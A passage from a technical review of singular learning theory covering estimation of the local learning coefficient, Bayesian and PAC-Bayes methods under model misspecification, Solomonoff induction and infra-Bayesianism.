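Here A and B limit how much the discarded modes change the gradient and the loss, Q limits the size of the gradient, and M limits the curvature. For Q = 10 and M = 20 the bound is 10A + 20B, so A = 0.05 and B = 0.025 would keep the difference to at most 1. The theorem assumes these limits rather than establishing them for a trained network. It also requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but a much smaller image network had a maximum curvature of about 150. They suggest changing the settings to allow larger values of M.

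The cut-off depends on the inverse temperature, the power to which the estimator raises the likelihood. Increasing it brings weaker modes into the estimate, so Chen and Murfet treat it as a control for resolution, and they cite Vaintrob on the importance of varying it. Their view agrees with much of the criticism, because the estimate then describes the patterns that matter at a chosen resolution rather than the limit of infinite data. If there is a clear gap between the modes, the estimate should stay nearly constant over a range of temperatures. With a power-law spectrum it would keep changing, and an LLC estimate would mean little without the temperature and sample size used to obtain it.

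## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a network trained on photographs or text by sampling parameters around the trained solution, because they cannot calculate the coefficient by hand.

### The exponent at a single minimum

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) at any local minimum w* of the expected loss L. V(ε) is the volume of parameters with L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ε in a ball around w* where no parameter has a lower loss than w*. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like a power of ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ(w*) is the LLC.

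This definition does not require w* to reproduce the true distribution or to be the best parameter in W. It uses only differences in loss, so the entropy cancels. The data source still matters because it determines L.

A low LLC means that a solution is easy for a particular model to implement, not that the function is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter model with output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table (w = 0) has an LLC of 1/16, while the identity function (w = 1) has an LLC of 1/2.

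Treating the LLC as a coefficient in the free energy requires stronger assumptions. The local formula F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − … uses losses on a sample, so noise near w* can invalidate it. Lau and colleagues derive the formula by assuming relatively finite variance inside the ball and that no equally good parameter nearby has a lower LLC. They do not assume realisability, and they say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data. Even realisability would not guarantee that condition at local minima with higher loss than the global minimum.

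Replacing L_n with L removes the noise. At every local minimum w*, the average of exp(−n[L(w) − L(w*)]) over the ball then depends only on volumes, and its negative logarithm grows like λ log n regardless of the variance of f. An LLC estimate can therefore describe the shape of the expected loss correctly without predicting where the posterior concentrates.

### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by

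λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over samples near w* − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The samples come from a tempered posterior with an added pull towards w*. Its density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimator is a local form of WBIC. The tempered average of nL_n(w) exceeds nL_n(w*) by about λ/β, so multiplying the difference by β gives an estimate of λ. The pull replaces the boundary of the ball. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it leaves the exponent unchanged for suitable values of γ.

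A bowl-shaped loss shows what the estimator counts. A direction with curvature h adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to λ̂. For a million observations and γ = 1, nβ is about 72,000. Directions with curvature well above 1/72,000 therefore add nearly ½ each, and much flatter ones add almost nothing.

For large networks, the usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with extra noise:

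1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples, record the average loss of w on the batch, and compute the gradient of that loss.
3. Multiply the gradient by nβ, add γ(w − w*), and move w against the total by half the step size.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with variance equal to the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, and discard the losses recorded before they level off.
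6. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by nβ.

Using batches makes each step cheap, but there is no longer a guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution.

### How estimates go wrong

If w* is not a minimum, λ̂ can be negative. When the sampler settles around a nearby point with lower loss, λ̂ falls by nβ times the difference in loss. With a million observations, a difference of only 0.0001 reduces λ̂ by about 7. The same thing happens if w* is a local minimum but the sampler moves to a lower one.

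Smaller steps, a shorter run or a stronger pull can prevent this, but the sampler may then explore too little. If the pull is very strong, the samples depend more on it than on the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10. In their experiments on image networks, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and report that these were rare.

They consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples do not spread out in the time available and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push λ̂ too high or make the calculation overflow. To check the step size, they compute how often a sampler that corrects its own numerical errors would accept the proposed steps, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent.

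Sampling noise in the data adds another error. Under relatively finite variance, Watanabe's formula for WBIC implies that the estimate at an optimal parameter differs from λ by a random amount. In the realisable case, this amount is about √(λ/(2 log n)) or less. For λ = 1,000 and a million observations, that is about 6, or 0.6 per cent of λ.

No choice of sampler settings can correct for a failure of the variance condition. On Watanabe's curve, where the model's mean bends around the truth, λ is 1/4. With a million observations, the tempered posterior concentrates around the minimum of the sample loss, well away from the true optimum. If w* were set to the true optimum, the estimate would average about −3. If w* were set to the sample minimum, which training would find, the estimate would be close to 1/2 on most samples, because the sample loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum there. That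 estimate would look plausible even though it is twice the true λ.

### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, are the most realistic networks with known learning coefficients, which are given by a formula that Aoyagi published in 2024. Lau and colleagues tested estimates against this formula on 545 random deep linear networks, with roughly a thousand to a hundred million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They drew the true weights at random, gave about half of the matrices a random rank, and used each network to generate 100,000 or a million observations. The estimates agreed closely with the formula at all sizes. They remained accurate when w* was a minimum found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains with gradients from small random batches, instead of the true parameter.

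All these tests were realisable and used noise-free data, so the true parameter minimised the loss on every sample. The agreement is good evidence that the sampler measures the geometry correctly, but these tests could not detect errors caused by noisy data or misfit.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* also compares SGLD with a slower sampler that uses every observation at each step and corrects its numerical errors. The test network had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and generated the data sets, which had 100 to 100,000 observations, so this case was realisable too. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, so using batches does little harm here, but the exact LLC of this network is unknown.

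Watanabe's 2012 experiment with matrices of too low a rank provides a small check for misspecified models, but it covers only an easy kind of misspecification.

### Networks trained on photographs and text

With real data, researchers have no exact values and can only compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, with five random seeds per setting. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one at a time. Most runs reached the same training loss of zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy.

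Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of transformers. As Kurumadani recounts in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), changes in the estimate divided training into stages, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in the network's behaviour and internal computation. Wang and colleagues developed a refined version of the LLC and used it to track how attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, specialised.

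*Patterning* tests such measurements by intervening in training. In a language model with 3 million parameters, it identifies the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Giving these tokens more weight in training made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation. The theory behind the intervention uses a posterior based on the expected loss, which avoids the noise problem.

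None of these measurements requires realisability, but they do not test the variance condition either.

### Values calculated by hand

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but generalises much later, and abruptly. Cullen and colleagues study this in networks that add numbers modulo p. Their general LLC formula applies near a solution that computes the sums exactly, so it concerns the realisable setting. Levine notes that exact solutions exist with 2p − 1 hidden units.

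A memorising network is accurate only on the training pairs. Cullen and colleagues compare it with a generalising network using the loss on a fixed training set, where both are nearly perfect. In their experiments, LLC estimates from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation.

Kurumadani derives upper bounds on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer, and explicitly assumes realisability. The bound on 2λ is the number of terms whose sizes fit within a fixed total, taking the smallest first and counting a fraction of a term if only part of it fits. Take a network with one input, one output, ten tanh units and no biases, and let the target be zero. The ten incoming weights set the total at 10, and the ten outgoing weights limit the count to ten terms. There is one term of each size 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which are the powers of x in the series for tanh. The first three terms use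 9 of the 10, leaving room for a seventh of the next, so λ is at most 11/7, or about 1.57, whereas half the number of parameters is 10. With a single input, the bound equals the known exact value.

If the inputs are symmetric about zero, replacing the zero target with x² leaves this value unchanged, as it does with a single hidden unit. For most other misspecified targets, K has a different form and the bound may not apply.

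### Learning from rewards

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where the weights w determine an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The *regret* G(w), which is the highest expected reward in the model minus the expected reward of w, replaces the excess loss. The generalised posterior is proportional to exp(−nG_n(w)) times the prior, where G_n estimates the regret from n recorded episodes. Other policies may have produced these episodes, so G_n weights each one by its probability under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

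The theorem requires that no possible episode have negative regret. This holds, for instance, if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy, so the requirement plays much the same role as realisability. Under this requirement, the variance condition holds at every optimal policy, because regret that averages zero and is never negative must be zero in every episode the policy can produce.

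At a worse local minimum, typical episodes have positive regret. A small change in w alters their probabilities to first order, and the resulting noise has second-order variance. If G rises more slowly than quadratically, this variance can be much larger than the increase in regret, so at such minima the theorem requires the assumption that the variance is at most a constant times the increase.

In the accompanying experiment, a simulated mouse searched for cheese on a grid of 11 × 11 cells. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. The grid is small enough to compute the regret exactly. It stayed nearly level for long periods and then dropped sharply. The estimated LLC rose at each drop, as these averages over 25 trained networks show:

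| Policy | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The middle policy resembles what AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation, because the mouse moves competently but heads for the corner instead of the cheese. If such a policy is a local minimum, the free energy formula implies that the generalised posterior can put more mass near it than near the optimal policy until there is enough data.

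The first two policies are suboptimal, so the theorem does not guarantee the variance condition for them. But the estimator targets the noise-free version of the formula, which does not need the condition. During the last phase, the estimate gradually fell although the policy hardly changed, so the estimate evidently depends on both the policy and how the weights implement it.

### Bounds for learners that are not Bayesian

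*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves two results about the LLC that do not involve a posterior. The more general one is that at any local minimum, the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards.

The proof uses coordinates in which the excess loss near the minimum is u_1² + … + u_r², where r is the rank, plus a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the set of parameters with excess loss below ε, and the volume of the enlarged set shrinks like ε^(r/2). The original volume must shrink at least as fast, so λ is at least r/2. This argument requires only an analytic loss, so it holds with or without realisability.

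Their other result bounds the expected loss of a trained network, and it does assume realisability. Let w0 be a parameter that attains the lowest possible expected loss. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), every w within a certain distance δ of w0 satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λMB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here λ is the LLC at w0, B is the largest possible loss near w0, M and C are constants, and η is any positive number. The bound applies no matter how the learner found w, so it covers gradient descent if training ends close enough to w0.

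The bound is loose for realistic sample sizes. With λ = 7 and M = B = 1, the square-root term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until n reaches about 129,000, and the term Cδ² does not shrink with more data. The proof first derives a bound in terms of the Hessian rank, then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large, so keeping the rank would give a bound at least as tight.

The bound distinguishes between parameters that compute the same function. Muta and Imaizumi factor a 10 × 3 matrix of rank 1 into a 10 × 2 and a 2 × 3 matrix in three ways. The LLC is 7 for two of the factorisations and 10.5 for the third, while half the number of parameters is 13. In one of the factorisations with λ = 7, the Hessian rank is 12 rather than 2λ = 14, because the rank does not count contributions above second order. In networks with smooth GELU units, twice the estimated LLC roughly bounded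 the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic, did not clearly show the same pattern.

### Posterior and gradient descent

Singular learning theory can explain what training finds only with the further assumption that gradient descent tends to select the same parameters as the posterior. Neither realisability nor the variance condition implies this. *Patterning* calls the correspondence a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support.

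Levine poses a test case called "opposing staircases". When training a deep linear network from small initial weights, gradient descent learns the singular values of the target matrix in turn, largest first. With two layers and suitably aligned starting weights, the learned strength a of a singular value s follows

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. If a starts at one millionth, it reaches half its final value after 6.9τ for s = 1 and after 13.1τ for s = 0.5. When the singular values are learned at well-separated times, the loss falls in steps, with long plateaus in between. The problem is to prove or refute that a suitable version of the LLC rises as the loss falls.

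In the matrix example of the previous section, the posterior also learns larger singular values first, but it does so as the amount of data grows. Learning a singular value half as large takes roughly four times as many observations, whereas gradient descent on a fixed loss takes only about twice as long. The same order of learning can therefore arise from different mechanisms.

The plateaus lie near saddle points, where some nearby parameters have a lower loss. The LLC is undefined there, because the volume of parameters with L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ε does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests instead using the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

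This candidate does not rise even in the smallest case, a network with one weight in each of two layers and loss ½(s − ab)². At the saddle a = b = 0, the loss is within ε of the saddle's value when |ab| is below about ε/s. The area of this region is of order ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2. In larger networks the candidate cannot exceed 1 at a saddle, because a surface of parameters with exactly the saddle's loss passes through the saddle, and the volume of the region around this surface where the loss is within ε of that value shrinks no faster than in proportion to ε. The candidate therefore cannot produce a staircase that climbs well above 1 before training reaches a minimum.

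Simulations support the general idea. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* applies a modified estimator to a deep linear network during training. The estimate rises each time the loss drops from one saddle to the next. The mouse experiment shows a similar pattern in a nonlinear network.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect some agreement between SGD and Bayesian inference. Cullen and colleagues point out that SGD with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a tempered posterior, and Levine cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. *Patterning* adds experimental support. It used posterior calculations to choose changes to the training data, and those changes had the predicted effects on networks trained with SGD.

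But step size and batch size affect training and do not appear in the posterior. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) measures their effect in a two-layer linear network. With small steps or large batches, the average loss curve closely followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. With larger steps or smaller batches, the curve departed from gradient flow, and equations that include the noise predicted it much better. The ResNet18 results also show that the LLC of the final solution depends on these settings, although stronger noise lowered the LLC, which is the direction the posterior favours among equally good solutions.

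Grokking is more direct evidence that SGD differs from the Bayesian posterior. The data set is fixed, so the posterior does not change during training, and according to Cullen and colleagues it already favours the generalising solution. SGD still stays near the memorising solution for a long time.

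## Bayesian and PAC-Bayes methods that tolerate a wrong model

Even when a learner computes the posterior exactly, a wrong model can give the posterior the wrong width and greatly increase the amount of data needed to learn. Researchers have responded by changing the update rule, the quantity the learner minimises, or the set of hypotheses.

### Credible sets of the wrong width

As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model approaches a normal distribution, even if the model is misspecified. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this distribution is centred at the maximum likelihood estimate with covariance J⁻¹/n, where J is the Hessian of L at w0.

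The estimate has a different covariance across samples. To leading order, the estimate differs from w0 by J⁻¹ times the sample average of the gradient ∇log p(x|w0). This gradient has covariance I for one observation, the same matrix as in the formula for ν, so the estimate has covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance*. It equals J⁻¹/n in the realisable case, where I = J.

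A 95 per cent *credible set* is a region with posterior probability 0.95. For the normal model with data of variance 4, this set extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean. But the sample mean has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the set contains the best parameter in only 67 per cent of samples. More data do not raise this percentage, because the width of the set and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. If the data had variance 1/4, the set would contain the best parameter in more than 99.9 per cent of samples.

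Only the width of the posterior needs correcting here, not the estimate. Bochkina (2022) notes in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that when the true distribution is unknown, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the sandwich covariance. One way to correct the width is bagging, the approach of *Variational bagging* (2025). Bagging averages the results of fitting the model to many resampled copies of the data. With exact posteriors and resamples of size n, the normal example has a variance of 4/n between fits and 1/n within each, for a total of 5/n, slightly more than the 4/n needed.

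Another way is to raise the likelihood to a power β, which tempers the posterior and changes its covariance to J⁻¹/(βn). The table shows the effect, to leading order in 1/n, on the normal model with a flat prior and data of variance 4.

| Power β | Coverage of the 95 per cent set | n × (Gibbs loss − L0) | n × (Bayes loss − L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 83% | 3 | −1 |
| 1/4 | 95% | 4 | −4 |

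Lowering β to 1/4 corrects the coverage. It also improves the averaged prediction, because the wider posterior adds a little of the variance that the model lacks. A single draw from the posterior predicts worse, because draws are more scattered. With several parameters, a single β gives the right covariance only if I is proportional to J.

The theorem about credible sets requires an invertible J, so it does not cover singular models. The loss formulas behind the table are more general. Under relatively finite variance, tempering by a fixed power β changes the excess Gibbs loss to (λ/β + ν)/n and the excess Bayes loss to ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n, where ν can depend on β but the learning coefficient λ does not.

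### Regression with uneven noise

Misspecification can also make a Bayesian learner overfit on finite samples. The main experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* uses the coin-flip design described earlier, in a linear regression with up to 50 inputs. Only four inputs affect the output, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Half the observations are "easy" points, where every input and the output are exactly zero. The other half have normally distributed inputs and noise of variance 1/20.

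Although the model is misspecified, its best distribution has the right coefficients, uses only the four relevant inputs, and has a noise variance of 1/40, which is the correct average. The prior covers submodels with different numbers of inputs and gives more weight to those with fewer.

The posterior nevertheless moved towards submodels with many irrelevant inputs. Over the first 100 observations, the average squared error was about three times that of the best distribution. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took far more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. In a control experiment where every observation had noise of variance 1/40, standard Bayesian regression performed very well, and adding irrelevant inputs made almost no difference.

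Overfitting persists because it improves the log loss. Uncertainty about a coefficient increases the predictive variance in proportion to the square of that coefficient's input, so it has no effect at the easy points. A posterior with a low noise variance and many uncertain coefficients therefore makes narrow predictions at the easy points and wide ones elsewhere. These predictions match the uneven noise better than any single distribution in the model can, which produces the hypercompression described earlier. The estimate of the regression function gets worse because the posterior mean includes many spurious coefficients.

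Grünwald and van Ommen stress that they have not proved formal inconsistency, because they could test only finite numbers of inputs and observations. The effect shrinks but does not disappear if the easy points also have a little noise.

### Choosing a lower learning rate

Tempering also repairs this regression. Grünwald and van Ommen call the power β a *learning rate* because a lower value makes the posterior respond more slowly to data. In a version of the experiment with polynomials and 100 observations, a learning rate of about 0.4 removed most of the overfitting.

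The central condition from the theory of fast rates helps explain why. Suppose that the average of exp(−βf) under q is at most 1 for every w, and define

p_β(x|w) = q(x) · exp(−β f(x,w)).

Each p_β has total probability at most 1, and it equals q at w0, where f is zero. Its likelihood is the original likelihood raised to the power β, times a factor that does not depend on w. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior of a new model that contains q, except that some of the model's distributions may have total probability below 1. The excess loss in the new model is βK, so λ and m do not change.

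For the normal model with data of variance 4, the highest such power is 1/4, and p_β is then the normal distribution with mean w and variance 4. If the learner can find the right β, tempering corrects the variance without requiring knowledge of q.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose β with a method called *SafeBayes*:

1. List candidate powers from 1 down to 2⁻⁸, each lower than the last by a factor of 2^(1/3).
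2. For each power, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Record the average loss on the next observation of a parameter drawn from that posterior.
4. Choose the power with the lowest total.

The third step uses the Gibbs loss because scoring the averaged prediction would favor the same mixtures that cause the overfitting. In the experiments, choosing β by its marginal likelihood or by cross-validation with log loss failed for this reason. Cross-validation with squared error worked well.

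SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach the same squared error when the data included the easy points, as one would expect if half the data carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the experiments that averaged over submodels. In theory, its posterior, averaged over all sample sizes so far, is guaranteed to concentrate on the best distribution. The proof assumes that the prior puts enough mass near that distribution and that the ratios between the model's densities are uniformly bounded. Normal models do not satisfy the second assumption.

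The method also requires a lot of computation. With 25 candidate powers and 1,000 observations, it must compute 25,000 posteriors, which have exact formulas in linear regression but not in neural networks.

SafeBayes also does not correct every effect of misspecification. In the normal example, the Gibbs loss is lowest at β = 1, so SafeBayes would choose that value and leave the coverage at 67 per cent. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material to their paper that tempering cannot fix some problems of misspecification.

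### A bound that holds for any source

*PAC-Bayes* theory bounds the expected loss of a randomly drawn parameter in terms of its training loss, without describing the posterior exactly. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" means that the bound holds with a stated probability.

In what follows, let L and L_n refer to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate of a classifier. Choose a prior and a number s > 0 before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over parameters satisfies

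(average over Q of L) ≤ (average over Q of L_n) + [D(Q‖prior) + log(1/δ)]/(ns) + s/8.

The proof has three steps. First, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for a fixed w, the average of exp(ns(L − L_n)) over samples is at most exp(ns²/8). Second, averaging over the prior and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of exp(ns(L − L_n)) is at most exp(ns²/8)/δ. Third, for any function g, the average of g under Q is at most D(Q‖prior) plus the logarithm of the prior average of e^g. Taking g = ns(L − L_n) gives the bound.

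The PAC-Bayes bound requires the observations to be independent draws from the same source, but its proof does not require the model to contain that source. If every parameter predicts badly, the training loss is high and the bound still holds. Like agnostic learning bounds, it limits the extra loss due to finite data but not the gap L0 − S.

The Q that minimises the right-hand side is proportional to the prior times exp(−nsL_n). For log loss this is the tempered posterior with β = s, though log loss must be bounded and rescaled before this version of the theorem applies.

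Singular geometry can make the bound much tighter. Let Q be the prior restricted to parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. The divergence of Q from the prior is −log V(ε), or about λ log(1/ε), and its average expected loss is at most L0 + ε. This argument does not require relatively finite variance, because V depends only on expected losses. With a million observations, ε = 0.001 and λ = 100, the best choice of s gives a complexity penalty of about 0.019, ignoring constants and δ. For a regular model with 10,000 parameters, λ is 5,000 and the penalty would be about 0.13. The penalty shrinks roughly like 1/√n, more slowly than the λ/n of the universal law, but the bound holds at every sample size.

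### How tight the bounds are for large networks

A bound on an error rate is *vacuous* if it is at least 1. Older bounds that grow with the number of parameters are usually vacuous for large networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that PAC-Bayes bounds suit such networks because the bounds depend on which hypotheses are likely under the prior rather than on how many hypotheses there are.

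Recent bounds usually rely on compression. If the prior gives a probability of about 2^(−b) to a network that can be described in b bits, then a Q that always picks that network has a divergence of about b log 2 from the prior. The bound then applies to that single network instead of a random draw.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this idea to models that classify the outputs of other language models as safe or unsafe. They started from existing safety models with up to 8 billion parameters and froze the original weights, so they had to describe only the update from fine-tuning. They use a refined bound that holds for all s at once, and it implies

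expected loss ≤ training loss + √([D + log((2 + √(2n))/δ)]/(2n)).

Their smallest updates have one trainable number per layer. For a 32-layer model, such an update takes 80 bits if each number is stored in two bits and all of them share one 16-bit scale. If δ = 0.05 and we also count the bits that record the description's length, the square root is 0.21 for 792 observations and 0.011 for 300,000.

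On BeaverTails, a data set with about 300,000 examples, the certified upper bounds on the five models' error rates ranged from 0.169 to 0.226. Nearly all of each bound is training error. Standard low-rank fine-tuning needed at least 0.8 million bits, which makes the square-root term of the bound at least 0.96, and its bounds were vacuous in every test. But the compressed models had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on test data.

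Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained similar results for models with billions of parameters that learn from automatically checked answers. They first trained a large update freely, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The bound still holds because it does not depend on how the learner found the final network. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy. The compressed models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of standard low-rank fine-tuning.

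These bounds do not carry over to the uncompressed networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for LLaMA 2 held for a version with two bits per weight, not for the original model. The judges' certificates also no longer apply if the prompts or the monitored model change, since new data would then come from a different source.

Compression lengths are related to singular geometry but do not estimate λ. A network with many flat directions can be stored with fewer digits per weight, but the 80-bit updates are short mainly because their designers allowed few trainable parameters.

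### Bounds that reward averaging

The usual PAC-Bayes bound controls the Gibbs loss. The Bayes loss is never higher, so the bound also holds for the averaged prediction, but minimising it ignores how much averaging reduces the loss. The Bayes posterior fails to keep a good average for the same reason.

Masegosa's *Learning under Model Misspecification* adds credit for diversity to the bound. If no parameter gives an observation a density above M, the second derivative of −log is at least 1/M² over the relevant range. It follows that

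−log(average of p(x|w)) ≤ average of −log p(x|w) − (variance of p(x|w))/(2M²),

where the averages and the variance are over Q. Subtracting the variance term gives a tighter bound, and minimising that bound favours parameters that disagree.

In the earlier example of an even split between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the Gibbs loss is 1.20 and the Bayes loss is 0.69. The variance is 0.16, so with M = 0.9 the new bound is 1.10. It captures only about a fifth of the gain from averaging, because the inequality uses the smallest curvature of −log over the whole range.

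Warren Morningstar, Alexander Alemi and Joshua Dillon developed multi-sample bounds for misspecified models. The quantity scored is the average of the predictions from k parameters drawn from Q. Its expected score is the Gibbs loss when k = 1 and approaches the Bayes loss as k grows, so a larger k captures more of the gain. In the same example, the expected score is 0.95 for k = 2. One can prove such a bound by treating each group of k parameters as a single hypothesis, but this multiplies the divergence from the prior by k.

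In the earlier example where the model's mean lies on a circle around the truth, even the two-sample bound (k = 2) continues to favour a spread-out Q as n grows, unlike the ordinary bound. This is because the average of two different predictions has a lower expected loss than either one.

These objectives are harder to connect with singular learning theory. The ordinary minimiser is the prior times an exponential of each parameter's loss, so volume determines where it concentrates. When the objective depends on how parameters combine, the minimiser does not have this form, and the volume around individual optima need not determine the result.

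### Including every computable model

A learner could also avoid misspecification by considering far more hypotheses. The *Solomonoff distribution* M is the extreme case, because it considers every program for a universal computer. It gives a string of data the probability that the computer would produce it from random input bits. Each program of b bits that produces the string contributes 2^(−b), so shorter programs count more.

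Troiani and Murfet connect M with the learning coefficient by constructing a program that imitates a Bayesian model:

1. Begin with a cell that contains the whole parameter set W.
2. Before producing observation t, divide the cell repeatedly and choose among the smaller cells according to their prior probabilities. Stop when log p(x|w) differs by at most 1/t² between any parameter in the cell and its centre.
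3. Draw observation t from the distribution at the centre of the cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next observation.

The errors of 1/t² add up to at most π²/6, or 1.64, however long the program runs. The probability that the program produces a given data set is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the probability under the Bayesian model. Since M includes this program,

−log M(X_1, …, X_n) ≤ F_n + constant,

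where the constant is the length of the program in bits times log 2, plus 1.64. If the free energy formula holds, the leading terms of this bound are nL_n(w0) + λ log n.

The cells become much finer than the data can resolve. After n observations their width is of order 1/n², so specifying one cell would take about 2 log n units of information per parameter, compared with ½ log n in a regular model. This extra precision does not increase the description length here, because M adds the probabilities of all programs that produce the data, and the total over all the cells that fit approximates the integral in the free energy.

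The comparison with F_n holds for every data set, but it requires observations with finitely many possible values, a computable model and prior, and probabilities that stay above a positive minimum. The formula with λ also requires relatively finite variance. If the variance condition fails, the bound still holds with the actual free energy in place of the formula.

For an unrealisable model, nL_n(w0) has expected value nL0. On average, the bound therefore exceeds the entropy of the data, nS, by n(L0 − S) plus the terms of order log n.

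The bound includes this excess, but M's code length may not. If the true distribution is computable, M also includes a program that samples from it, and the code length exceeds that distribution's own log loss by at most a constant. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long, which adds 6,931 nats to the bound. If the misspecified model's gap is 0.1 nats per observation, the program gives a better bound after about 69,000 observations, ignoring smaller terms. Using M therefore replaces the assumption that one network architecture can realise the true distribution with the much weaker assumption that some program can generate the data. However, no algorithm can compute M exactly. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so it does not establish that code lengths under M grow like λ log n.

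### Replacing distributions with sets

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, makes each hypothesis less specific. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and an agent judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. The aim is to give guarantees for an agent too small to contain an exact model of its environment.

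For example, hypothesis w could be the set of all distributions with mean w and variance at most 4. The data with variance 4 that lie outside the normal model then satisfy one of these hypotheses. An agent that learns which one can rely on the mean without knowing anything else about the distribution.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider all the models and priors within a small distance of a given one. When observations are continuous and very precise, some of these nearby alternatives can lead to almost any posterior conclusion. Suppose someone wants the posterior to favour particular parameters. The exact data observed had a tiny probability under every parameter, so that person can reduce it to zero for all the others while barely changing the model, leaving only the favoured parameters possible. The same small changes have little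 effect on a plan's expected utility before the data arrive. Owhadi and colleagues find that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of how a plan would have performed on data that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel proved that under this rule, a plan that is best before the data arrive remains best afterwards. In 2024 Kosoy proved bounds on *regret* for repeated choices among actions whose outcomes come from unknown sets of distributions. Regret here is the shortfall from the utility the agent could have guaranteed if it had known those sets. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a broader class of sequential decisions, with upper and lower bounds that do not match exactly.

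These guarantees still require the environment to stay within one of the agent's hypotheses. Larger sets make this requirement easier to satisfy, but they lower the utility the agent can guarantee, and their worst case can be hard to compute. The regret bounds do not involve the learning coefficient, and what would replace the volume of nearly optimal parameters when each parameter stands for a set is an open question.
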